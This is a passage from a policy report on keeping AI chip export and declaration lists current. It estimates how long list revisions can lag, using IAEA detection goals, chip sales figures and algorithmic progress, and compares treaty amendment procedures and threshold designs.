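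Tencent, one of the richest companies in China, trained a model of this size despite the threefold cost. The extra cost matters more for runs a hundred times larger, where it comes to billions of dollars and the buyer also has to find hundreds of thousands of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

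Gupta and colleagues make a stronger case about dangers that require only a fixed level of ability. If a model of Hunyuan-Large's quality were already dangerous, a threefold cost would have done little to reduce the danger, and each improvement in software would have weakened that effect further. The controls did more to limit how many large models Chinese companies could train and run at once.

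## How long a delay in revising an AI hardware list would be dangerous?

An AI hardware list can safely be revised about three to six months late if its purpose is to stop a single large company from training a dangerous model. For this to hold, the list must have a low floor, meaning a minimum threshold well below the newest chips, so that it also covers their successors. Without a floor, even a two-week delay could be too long.

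These figures come from two calculations made for this report. One gives the share of the world's AI computing capacity that a list misses after a given delay. The other gives the time a buyer needs to gather enough unlisted chips for a dangerous training run.

### How the IAEA sets its deadlines

The IAEA faces a similar question when it decides how soon inspectors should detect missing nuclear material. It starts with the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimate assumes that the state has already built its workshops, tested the process and made the rest of the weapon. The agency then sets a detection goal of roughly the same length.

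| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds, such as plutonium oxide | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goal for metal is longer than the conversion time, probably because inspecting every store each week would cost too much.

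These goals apply to inspections, not to equipment lists. Governments can take years to revise a nuclear list and still meet the goals, because inspectors check the nuclear material separately. AI chips have no equivalent material to inspect, so if governments list a chip late, there may be no other check on the buyer.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares AI training with uranium enrichment. It describes breakout time, the minimum time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The AI equivalent would run from the first shipment of an unlisted chip to the end of a dangerous training run. In that time, the buyer would have to gather the chips, install them and train for perhaps three months.

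Governments have to revise an export list while the buyer is still gathering chips. They can revise a declaration list a little later, because a new entry can oblige a state to declare chips it already owns. Such a revision can still help during the training run if inspectors have time to visit and other governments have time to respond.

### The share of capacity a list misses

Suppose the world's computing capacity multiplies by g every year, and an unlisted type of chip makes up a fraction f of everything added. If capacity starts at C, it reaches C × g^L after L years, and C × (g^L − 1) of that is new. The unlisted part is f times the new capacity. Dividing by the total gives:

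share missed = f × (1 − g^(−L))

The formula assumes that growth is steady, f stays constant, buyers install chips as soon as they receive them, and nobody retires any. The table uses g = 3 for AI, because capacity tripled in 2025. It uses g = 1.02 for enrichment, because world capacity has grown roughly 2% a year since the early 2010s, to about 60 million SWU a year.

| Delay | AI, all new chips unlisted (f = 1) | AI, a fifth unlisted (f = 0.2) | Enrichment, all new machines unlisted (f = 1) |
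| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 31% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 1 year | 67% | 13% | 2% |
| 3 years | 96% | 19% | 6% |

An AI list that missed every new chip would lose as much coverage in 20 days as an enrichment list would in three years.

Ignoring retirements makes little difference for AI. Epoch AI considers them negligible because capacity is growing much faster than chips wear out. Retirements matter more for enrichment, where operators also replace old machines. If they replaced 4% of capacity a year, an enrichment list that missed every new machine would miss about 17% of capacity after three years, compared with 6% if they replaced none. An AI list that missed every new chip would still take only two months to miss 17%.

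The value of f depends on what the drafters overlooked. The worst realistic case would be missing a whole new generation of chips from the largest designer. Epoch's quarterly estimates imply that Nvidia's B200 made up about 27% of the computing capacity sold worldwide in its first quarter and 48% in its second. With f = 0.5, the formula gives a share of 36% after 14 months. The B200 and B300 reached roughly 40% by the end of 2025, so the formula is close enough for this purpose.

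Chips that companies design to avoid a limit have a much smaller f. The H20 made up under 3% of the capacity sold worldwide in 2024, but about 44% of the capacity that Nvidia and Huawei supplied to China that year, assuming Huawei sold all its chips there. A government worried about one country should therefore calculate f for that country.

A small share can also be a large number of chips. In the third quarter of 2025, the companies that Epoch tracks sold about 3.9 million H100-equivalents, and 1% of that is 39,000. Whether that many chips would be dangerous depends on what a buyer could train with them.

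### The time to gather enough chips

This calculation makes four assumptions:

- The dangerous run takes 10²⁶ operations.
- The developer is willing to train for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.
- Each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers.
- The developer gets 40% of that speed in practice.

Each chip then does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so the run needs about 32,000 chips.

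Nobody has established how much computing a dangerous model requires, but Anthropic has provided a reference point. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) states that most of the company's Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The assumed run is therefore large enough to produce a model close to the best of 2026.

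*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. Nesov is right, but that doesn't help much if models just behind the strongest ones are already dangerous.

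The other assumptions matter less. If developers get 30% of a chip's speed, as Sastry and colleagues assume, instead of 40%, the number of chips needed rises to about 43,000. A developer willing to wait six months instead of three would need 16,000.

Epoch's sales estimates show how quickly Nvidia's three chips for China would have reached this level. The table adjusts sales of each model for its 16-bit speed. It counts the H20 from January 2024 because Epoch estimates that Nvidia sold 139,000 in that quarter, far more than the small batches distributors had expected.

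| Chip | Chips needed for 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | Months until total sales reached that number | Months until a buyer with a quarter of sales had enough | Months until the US restricted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A800 | 103,000 | 10 | Never | 12 |
| H800 | 32,500 | 3 | Never | 8 |
| H20 | 217,000 | 4 | 11 | 15 |

In all three cases, the restriction came after total sales had passed the number needed for one run. It is less clear whether a single company could have gathered enough. A buyer with a quarter of the H800s would have ended up with about 29,000, slightly too few. If it had also bought a quarter of the A800s, it would have had almost exactly enough by the end of September 2023, about two weeks before the US published its revised thresholds. The sales estimates could easily be off by a quarter in either direction, so the buyer could also have fallen short or had enough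 earlier.

A buyer that took a quarter of H20 sales would have had enough by early December 2024, four months before the US acted. At about $12,500 each, 217,000 H20s cost $2.7 billion. A large technology company could afford that, but a start-up probably couldn't.

Revising the list promptly also achieves little if the government then grants licences freely. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimates that the US rule of January 2026 could let China buy chips equivalent to almost 900,000 H200s. That would be enough for about 27 of these runs at once. The figure is a ceiling, not a sales forecast, but it is far larger than anything a few months' delay in revising the list would let through.

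### Less computing for the same ability

The figure of 32,000 chips reflects what developers can do today, and better algorithms (model designs and training methods) will lower it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests of AI models on a single scale to compare models from different years. It estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

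At that rate, a developer could train a model of the same ability with about 5,400 chips one year from now and about 900 chips two years from now. The chips alone draw about 22 megawatts in a cluster of 32,000 H100s but under 4 megawatts in a cluster of 5,400, so the smaller cluster would be much harder to find by its electricity use.

Sales and algorithms therefore work together. If a buyer receives R unlisted chips a year, and the run needs N chips today, the buyer has enough after T years, where:

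R × T = N × 6^(−T)

A buyer that receives 2,500 H100-class chips a month would need 13 months to gather the 32,000 required for a training run. If better algorithms cut the number required sixfold each year, the buyer would have enough after 5.6 months, when the run would need only about 14,000. At 1,000 chips a month, the wait would fall from 32 months to under nine. Better algorithms shorten the wait most for slow buyers, so even a leak this small becomes dangerous within a year.

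A developer who tries to match an older model with far less computing may not get the full sixfold gain, because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). But going from 10²⁶ operations to a sixth of that is a fairly small change in scale, so the effect over a single year may be modest. With threefold gains, the buyer with 2,500 chips a month would need about seven months instead of 5.6.

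Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) cite estimates that such improvements can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggest that regulators could leave a safety margin of about tenfold. That margin would put the danger level here at 10²⁵ operations, or 3,200 chips.

### Pressure on thresholds from both sides

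As ordinary chips improve, regulators come under pressure to raise a hardware threshold, because an unchanged one would cover too many chips. The same is true of thresholds for training runs. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, the level at which the European Union's AI law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to either deal with a large number of models or raise their thresholds.

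As algorithms improve, officials have to lower a chip threshold to keep it equally strict. If a list covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a chip just below that does about 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a buyer needs about 107,000 of them for a run of 10²⁶ operations. A year later, 18,000 of the same chips would be enough to reach the same ability. To keep the number at 107,000, officials would have to cut the threshold to 800 within the year. In under two months, the threshold would have to fall below 3,600, so the list would cover Nvidia's second-best gaming card of 2025. Officials therefore can't keep up with better algorithms for long by lowering the chip threshold alone.

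Heim and Koessler note that when computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross a threshold, but this doesn't change how dangerous a model trained with that amount of computing is. Regulators who raise the threshold for this reason save work for themselves and the companies but accept more risk. They have a better reason to raise it if experience shows that models near the threshold are harmless, or if society gets better at defending itself. For the same reason, Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may have to fall.

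Aarne and Petrie go further and doubt that governments need to defend a fixed danger level. They expect the developers with the most chips to stay ahead and to use their stronger models to build defences. If so, an agreement could focus on the frontier as it advances.

This argument is persuasive for dangers that better AI can counter quickly, such as when defenders use it to find and fix software flaws before attackers do. It is less reassuring where defences take years to build. Governments can use the fixed figure of 32,000 chips, or even a rising one, if they accept the argument, but should plan for the sixfold fall if they reject it.

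Some dangers require too little hardware for any hardware list to prevent. Sastry and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. By the arithmetic above, about 32 H100s, or four ordinary servers, could perform that many operations in 90 days. If a specialised model trained with so little computation could help someone design a pathogen, revising the list faster would not prevent that.

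### Growth, run size and the floor

Slower growth would help little. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. At that rate, a list that missed every new chip would miss 27% of capacity after four months and 62% after a year. Epoch estimates that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. At the top of that range, the list would miss 38% after four months and 76% after a year. Even if growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, the list would miss a third of capacity after a year.

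The size of the dangerous run matters much more. The next table assumes that algorithms improve sixfold a year and that a buyer receives 25,000 chips a month, each just below a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia sold roughly four times that many H20s a month in late 2024.

| Run (operations) | Chips needed at the start | Months to gather enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 0.4 |
| 10²⁶ | 107,000 | 2.8 |
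| 5 × 10²⁶ | 536,000 | 7.3 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,070,000 | 9.9 |

The third row matches Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. If only models trained on that scale were dangerous, officials would have more than seven months to revise the list. If the danger began at 10²⁵ operations, they would have less than two weeks, which is too short for any committee.

The floor is the only factor drafters can choose. The table again assumes a run of 10²⁶ operations and algorithms that improve sixfold a year. Its last column roughly matches Nvidia's total H20 sales to China in late 2024, so it represents a government that pools a whole country's purchases.

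| What the list leaves out | Chips needed at the start | Months at 5,000 chips a month | Months at 25,000 | Months at 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The newest type, such as the B200 | 13,000 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chips below a TPP of 4,800 | 107,000 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Chips below a TPP of 1,600 | 322,000 | 11.5 | 5.6 | 2.3 |

A list with no floor, such as one that named particular chips, could miss the newest type, and the buyer in the middle column would then have enough chips in about two weeks. A floor of 4,800 would increase that time to nearly three months, and a floor of 1,600 to more than five. Slow chips are also harder to use together, because a cluster of 300,000 spends more time exchanging data than one of 13,000. The developer would probably get less than 40% of the chips' full speed, which would add to the delay.

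However, a low floor doesn't cover memory sold separately, and the last column shows that a government could still gather enough chips in one to two and a half months. An export list would probably be too late to stop the government.

A declaration list could tolerate a slightly longer delay because the government also needs about three months to train the model, so it would finish four to five months after the first shipment. If states needed a month to declare their chips and inspectors needed another month to act, the revised entry would have to take effect within two to three months of that shipment.

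Declarations would have to cover more than the leading AI developers, which probably use less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, Epoch AI estimates. A government could take over chips from many other owners for a large run. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, about three times what the assumed run needs.

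### The tolerable lag and the review interval

The range of three to six months comes from the middle column of the last table, with the floor between a TPP of 1,600 and 4,800. It applies to a large company that buys about 25,000 unlisted chips a month. For a government that pools its country's chips, the limit for a declaration list is three months or slightly less. The fastest US revision so far took 8 months, so the US government has not met this standard even when acting alone.

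The lag determines how often officials need to review the list. In the worst case, a new chip ships the day after a review and nobody considers it until the next one. The longest lag is therefore the interval between reviews plus the time from a review to the day the new entry takes effect.

| Time from review to effect | Longest review interval for a six-month lag | Longest review interval for a three-month lag |
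| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 5 months | 2 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 1 month |
| 4 months | 2 months | Impossible |

The US government gave companies about one month's notice in 2023. Under the IAEA's model protocol, an amendment takes effect four months after the Board adopts it, so a treaty that copied that procedure could not achieve a three-month lag.

Reviewing the list every three months seems a reasonable target, with any new entry taking effect within another three months. Most reviews would probably change nothing, since chip designers release a new generation only about once a year, but the short interval would help avoid leaving an unexpected product unexamined for months.

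Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing lists and thresholds "at least every year", because they can become too loose or too strict. They cite the US programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, which must review its list at least every two years, as a possible model. A quarterly review is consistent with their advice, since a yearly review is only the minimum. But a government that reviewed its list only once a year, and took a month to bring a change into force, could have a lag of 13 months. By then, a list that included none of the new chips would miss 70% of the world's computing capacity, and a developer could match today's models with a seventh of the computing.

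Heim and Koessler's recommendation is closer to the quarterly figure. They think regulators should check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating, and more often if algorithms or hardware start to improve faster. Their thresholds apply to training runs, and a regulator can change them without redefining any product, so the same interval may be harder to achieve for a hardware list.

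A yearly review would almost be enough with a floor of 1,600, but only if no buyer could get more than about 5,000 chips a month below that floor. By the end of 2024, Nvidia was selling H20s to China at more than 20 times that rate.

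## What procedures and wording could keep an AI hardware list current?

Officials can keep a list current by revising it quickly or by wording it so that it covers new chips without revision. A revised entry should take effect within about three to six months of a chip's first shipments, but no treaty procedure now in use is reliably that fast, so much depends on the wording. The safest wording covers every chip above a low threshold unless officials have exempted it, but it also produces the most paperwork.

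### Five ways to amend a list

| Procedure | Who has to agree | Time to take effect | National follow-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier group decision | Every member, usually at one meeting a year | Up to a year's wait for the meeting, then months or years | Each member changes its own rules |
| Amendment to the IAEA model protocol's annexes | The IAEA's Board, on the advice of an expert group | Four months after the Board adopts it | No ratification, though some states must update their laws |
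| Montreal Protocol adjustment | Two-thirds of the parties, if consensus fails | About a year from the proposal | No ratification |
| EU delegated regulation | The European Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | 68 days after adoption in 2025 | None, because it applies directly |
| US interim rule | One government | Three days after filing in November 2026 | None |

Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets parties adjust the timetable for phasing out a listed chemical without ratifying the change. Parties must receive a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt it, provided that majority includes most of the developing countries and most of the developed countries that vote. The adjustment then binds every party, normally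 six months after the official notice.

A year is too long for AI chips, but the voting rule is worth copying because no single government can block a change. The treaty's other weakness is that adjustments apply only to chemicals already on its lists. To add hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants, the parties had to amend the treaty. They agreed on the amendment in October 2016, and it took effect in January 2019 for the countries that had ratified it. Under an AI treaty with the same rules, governments could change a TPP threshold fairly easily, but they would need a new round of ratification to list HBM, which was probably the larger gap in past US controls.

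An amendment on the IAEA model can add new kinds of equipment as well as change numbers. However, its four-month wait starts only after the experts have reported and the Board has decided, and nobody had used the procedure by mid-2023. An AI treaty could shorten the wait to one month and require a review every quarter, so that no government would have to take the political step of starting one.

The European Union has a faster procedure. The European Commission adopted the 2025 edition of the EU's dual-use list on 8 September, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had two months to object. The list took effect on 15 November, 68 days after its adoption and one day after its publication, according to *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*. But the list mostly put decisions from 2024 into law, so the whole process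 took longer.

The Commission also found a way to update the EU list despite Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Akin's *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025) explains that Russia has blocked additions to the Arrangement's list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Commission may amend the EU list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted, for instance as members of supplier groups. In 2025 it included items that member states had committed to control, even though the Wassenaar Arrangement had not added them. Before that, the Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom had each introduced their own controls, and Akin warns that such national measures could leave the EU's single market with inconsistent rules.

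Willing governments can use the same approach for an AI export list, since each can restrict its own sales. It works less well for declarations, because a state that rejects a new entry has no duty to declare the equipment, and that state may be the one the others most want to inspect.

### What speed costs

A US interim rule is fast because the public comments on it after it takes effect. Companies could not comment on the text of the November 2026 rule before it applied to them, although it allows another 30 days for some shipments already on their way. The rule also makes assertions about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster describes these assertions as "contestable". Companies could therefore be unsure about the legal status of past business as well as future sales.

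Officials who write rules quickly also make mistakes. In February 2025 the government corrected the licence table for entry 3A090. According to the Federal Register (2025), the table had applied one licence requirement to the whole entry except the upper tier, when the requirement was meant for the upper tier. Another part of the regulations stated the requirement correctly, so the mistake probably did little damage, but an exporter who relied on the table would have applied the requirement to the wrong items.

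Announcing a change before writing it can also create doubt about which other rules still apply. When US officials said in May 2025 that they would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, they left doubt about a separate rule on chip factories. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China urged the Bureau of Industry and Security to confirm that the factory rule still applied, arguing that factories might otherwise think they could send unpackaged advanced chips to unapproved designers outside China without checking them.

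Amending a treaty's hardware list quickly also gives each state less control over its own obligations. A government that ratifies a list of accelerators may find two years later that a technical body has added memory, network switches or gaming cards. When negotiating the model protocol, several governments wanted a say in every amendment for this reason. They would presumably ask for the same in an AI treaty, where amendments would come much more often.

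### Listing a product temporarily

Officials can reduce this conflict by listing a product for a limited time while governments consider a permanent entry. US export rules have a category for this, 0Y521, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security can put an unlisted item for one year. The bureau can normally renew the listing twice, for a year each time, if the US government has proposed the item to the relevant supplier group. In January 2020 the bureau used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada, and the bureau renewed the listing a year later.

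The time limit gives officials a reason to persuade other governments, because the control normally lapses if they don't try. The letter that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025 imposed a similar control on one company, but it had no end date or plan for a permanent entry. Other chip designers could still sell a similar product until they received their own letters.

If a temporary listing turns out to be a mistake, it mostly harms the seller. Six months without sales is a heavy loss when a newer model will replace the chip in a year. A treaty could limit the harm by letting sales continue while owners declare the chips. Declarations would be enough for inspectors, but not for an export control meant to keep the chips out of a country.

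### A draft treaty on superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft AI treaty that includes a temporary power. The paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in California, proposes that governments halt the development of AI far more capable than humans, starting with the United States and China. Those two countries would form an Executive Council, which could later admit others, and a technical body would run the system.

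The Director-General, who heads the technical body, could change some limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. These limits include the amount of computing allowed in a training run and the number of chips a site may hold without monitoring. Each change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, and any Council member could veto it.

Hardware definitions would change more slowly. The Director-General could propose a new definition of an AI chip, but unlike some other changes, it could not take effect at once. The draft sets no deadline for deciding on the proposal, and it leaves the precise definition to an annex that negotiators would still have to write.

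Scher and colleagues reduce the need for new definitions by counting the computing power at a site instead of listing products. They argue that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. Under their proposal, a group of chips needs monitoring if it exceeds 16 Nvidia H100s in either computing power (a total TPP of about 253,000) or memory (1,280 gigabytes). Two of Nvidia's Rubin chips, with a TPP of 140,000 each, exceed the computing limit, so the rule would cover them without anyone having to add Rubin to a list.

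Owners would have to register their chips within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and states would update the registers at least every 90 days. That interval is close to the quarterly review a hardware list would need. But if the Director-General cut the site limit from 16 H100s to eight, the change would lapse well before most registers were next due for an update. If this temporary power lasted six months, inspectors would have time to see what the new limit had revealed.

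The draft relies on agreement between two rivals. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can decide quickly, but other countries would then accept frequent changes without a vote. Either Council member could also end an emergency measure by withholding approval, and would have an obvious reason to do so if it had just installed large numbers of an unlisted chip.

The authors expect better algorithms to make any fixed site limit too loose. They use an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year, slower than the sixfold rate used above to estimate the tolerable delay. Even at this slower rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below one H100 within three years to stay equally strict. A few months later, a single RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025, would exceed it. This is one reason they also want governments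 to restrict research on AI algorithms. Without such restrictions, the Council would eventually have to monitor home computers, even if it met every week.

### An imagined accelerator

Suppose a company starts shipping an accelerator in March 2027, built only for running models. It performs 575 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers and can't use longer formats, so its TPP is 2,300. It has 750 square millimetres of modern logic, which gives it a performance density of 3.1. Four stacks of HBM4 provide 144 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 11 terabytes per second, more than three times that of an H100.

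The chip is just outside the US entry, whose lower tier starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a performance density of 3.2. Together, 100,000 of these chips have the TPP of about 15,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 330,000, and bandwidth matters more for running models.

The table shows how five kinds of entry would apply to this chip. It also includes the H100, an older chip that is still dangerous in large numbers, and Nvidia's second-best gaming card of 2025, which has a TPP of about 3,600.

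| Entry | Imagined chip | H100 | Gaming card |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The present US thresholds | Missed | Caught | Left out |
| A transistor limit that rises on the US schedule | Caught | Caught | Needlessly caught |
| At least a tenth of the leading chip's TPP | Missed | Caught for now | Left out |
| Designed to train or run large AI models | Caught if the seller is honest | Caught | Left out |
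| TPP of 1,600 or more, or any HBM, unless excused | Caught | Caught | Caught until excused |

The draft treaty's site limit would also work well here. Under the TPP limit alone, an owner could install 110 of the imagined chips without monitoring, but nine are enough to exceed the memory limit, which makes the site limit about twelve times stricter for this chip. The memory limit would be less effective against a design with a small amount of very fast memory, because it is based on gigabytes rather than bandwidth.

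### Thresholds that rise on a schedule

Officials can write future increases into an entry when they first adopt it. The US rule of January 2025 on chip factories does this with transistor counts. It tells factories to presume that any logic chip made with a "16/14 nanometre" process or a more advanced one belongs in the upper tier of 3A090. A factory can set the presumption aside in three ways:

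- The US government has approved the chip's designer, or the designer qualifies for a temporary status.
- The factory packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that it has fewer transistors than the limit.
- An approved packaging company confirms the same.

The limit is 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the Federal Register. The published explanation gives no figure for 2028, so read literally, the limit would drop back to 30 billion that year. This is presumably a drafting error, but setting limits by schedule makes such errors possible.

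The table treats the transistor limit as a separate entry. At the H100's density of about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, the imagined chip would have about 74 billion transistors, far above the limit. The gaming card has about 46 billion and no HBM, so it also exceeds the 2027 limit. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor from 2023, has 92 billion.

Under the actual rule, approved designers avoid most of this over-coverage. Nvidia and Apple were among the first 33 approved companies. But if an approved company designed the imagined chip, officials would judge it by its TPP and density, and it would fall outside 3A090. The rule is meant to catch designers who lie about a chip's performance, so it doesn't stop a designer from honestly building just below the threshold.

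From 2025 to 2029, the schedule raises the limit by about 7.5% a year ((40 ÷ 30)^(1/4) ≈ 1.075). That is close to the recent growth in gaming cards' TPP and far below the 50% to 70% a year for data-centre accelerators. The slow pace makes sense because the increases are meant to release ordinary chips from control. Chips with HBM get no increase, so the most worrying products remain subject to the original limit.

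In 2023, US officials told factories to treat a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign. By January 2025, they had found that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds, and that a customer could order a chip with just under 50 billion and have another company package it into something more powerful. The new rule therefore counts all the transistors in the finished package.

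Fewer designers can use the transistor count under the November 2026 rule. According to a South Korean trade newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the rule closed the second and third routes to designers in China, Russia and other countries of concern, and in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, as well as to designers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these countries. The aim was to stop Chinese-owned shell companies in Southeast Asia from splitting designs into chips below the limit and ordering them from Korean or Taiwanese factories. The yearly figures presumably still apply to designers elsewhere.

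Regulators can also postpone dates set in advance. Under the January 2025 rule, designers in friendly countries had to apply for approval by 13 April 2026 to keep their special status without interruption. Six days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved it to 31 December.

A schedule for TPP itself would be riskier. If the threshold of 4,800 rose 41% a year from November 2023, the growth rate of Nvidia's 8-bit speeds up to June 2026, it would reach about 15,000 in March 2027 and still cover the H100. At 70% a year, the rate after Rubin arrived, it would reach about 28,000 and no longer cover the H100 or the H200. The imagined chip would not be covered either way. Scheduled increases make sense only for limits that mainly catch ordinary products, and even then officials should be able to cancel the next increase.

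### Thresholds tied to the frontier

A frontier-linked entry sets its threshold as a share of the best chip on sale, so the threshold rises whenever a better chip ships, and nobody has to predict how fast chips will improve. If the share is a tenth and the best chip is Rubin, with a TPP of 140,000, the threshold is 14,000.

Governments would still have to agree on which figure to use for the best chip. Nvidia's higher figure for Rubin, 200,000, would put the threshold at 20,000, and the H100, at 15,800, would drop off the list. With the lower figure, the H100 would stay on the list until somebody sold a chip with a TPP above 158,000, perhaps in 2027.

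Nvidia had shipped 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, enough for more than 100 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ operations each. The launch of a faster chip does not make them less useful.

A list entry whose limit moves with the frontier is defensible only if the danger is that buyers will keep up with the best developers. The US rule of January 2026 on sales to China seems to rest partly on this idea. It eased licensing for the H200 and what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "less advanced chips", but it uses fixed limits, so the next generation won't become eligible automatically.

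Drafters could keep the automatic updating without releasing older chips from control by testing each chip only once, when it first ships. A chip with at least a tenth of the leading chip's TPP at that time would go on the list and stay there until governments voted to remove it. The H100 would remain listed because it was the leading chip in 2022. The imagined chip would still escape control unless the test also covered bandwidth. Its bandwidth is half of Rubin's, so a threshold of a tenth or even a quarter of Rubin's bandwidth would cover it.

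### Definitions by purpose

Nuclear safeguards mostly define their requirements by function. Goodman and Stern point out that a state's basic agreement with the IAEA does this, so its requirements apply to any version of the nuclear fuel cycle. They consider the two annexes unusual for writing one period's technology into a legal text.

An AI entry could cover chips "designed to train or run large AI models", in any number format and with any kind of memory. It would apply to the imagined chip from its first day of sale and would never need a new formula. But the seller decides how to describe the chip, and might market the same one for recommending videos, which the US rule of November 2026 treats as a harmless use of data centres.

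Officials could reject some descriptions of a chip's intended use by looking at the hardware. A chip that can multiply only 4-bit numbers is useless for most weather forecasting, and few buyers would pay for HBM4 memory to run a games console. More flexible accelerators are harder to judge because they do have other uses. Governments would also interpret the wording differently, so inspectors couldn't easily compare the totals they declare.

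The draft treaty defines AI chips by both purpose and capability. They are chips "designed primarily for AI computations", but hardware made for something else may also count if owners can effectively repurpose it. The definition would therefore include gaming cards whenever data centres used them, although Scher and colleagues still rely on the site limit to decide what needs monitoring. It seems right for an AI list to use purpose this way, to extend an entry to unexpected designs, but to rely on a number in most cases.

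### A low floor with exemptions

In a low-floor entry, the drafters set the threshold well below the chips that worry them, then exempt products that officials have examined. The entry in the last row of the table has a floor of 1,600 TPP and also covers any processor packaged with HBM. A new chip above this floor is controlled from the day it ships, and its maker has to show why it should be exempt.

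Slow decisions hurt the chip maker under a low floor, because its chips stay covered while it waits for an exemption, whereas under an ordinary entry chips can be exported freely until the government acts. The US factory rule softens this by giving some designers a temporary status while the government considers their applications, but that status expires after 180 days even if the government has not yet decided.

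The main drawback is the number of reports. Nvidia sells gaming cards by the million, and a floor of 1,600 covers many of them. If every owner had to declare every card, inspectors would spend their time on households and small businesses. The drafters would have to exempt ordinary gaming cards from the start or require declarations only above a certain amount per site. About 70 of the cards in the table would fit under the draft treaty's computing limit of 16 H100s.

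A limit per site is easier to use for declarations than for exports, because an owner knows how many chips are in the building, while an exporter selling eight chips may not know how many the customer already has. An export list therefore needs a floor for individual products. To keep licence applications manageable, a government could require a notice instead of a licence for most chips between the floor and the main threshold.

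Collecting reports from factories would also cut the paperwork. Only a few companies can manufacture advanced chips, so the Bureau of Industry and Security required them to report on designers that the government had not yet approved. Each quarter, they list the designer, the product and the quantity sold, with about a month to file. A treaty body could collect similar figures for all accelerators and compare them with what owners declare. If factories had shipped 500,000 chips to a country whose owners declared 400,000, inspectors would know that 100,000 were unaccounted for even before they suspected a particular site.

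Exemptions can also go out of date. The case for excusing gaming cards, for example, weakened when a modified driver unlocked the RTX 4090. Exemptions should therefore expire after a year or two unless officials renew them. Excusing whole companies, as the US factory rule does, saves effort but requires more trust. This works better for a government dealing with its own firms than for a treaty between rivals, because each rival would want its national champion excused.

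### Quick to add, slow to remove

A list would be easier to keep current if its procedures were faster for additions than for removals. A technical body could add a chip for six months on its own authority, and member governments would then vote on a permanent entry. Raising the performance threshold or deleting an older chip would always need a vote first, because a mistaken removal may release hundreds of thousands of chips that governments can't easily recover. A mistaken addition would lead to some lost sales and paperwork.

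These rules would cover the imagined chip without revision, because it has HBM and its TPP is above the floor. Its owners would include it in their next quarterly declaration. A chip with a TPP of 1,500 that used no HBM and kept all its data in fast memory on the processor would escape at first. A quarterly review would find it within about three months of its first shipments, and a temporary listing could then take effect within days. Before then, an export official who suspected a particular buyer could use a catch-all rule.

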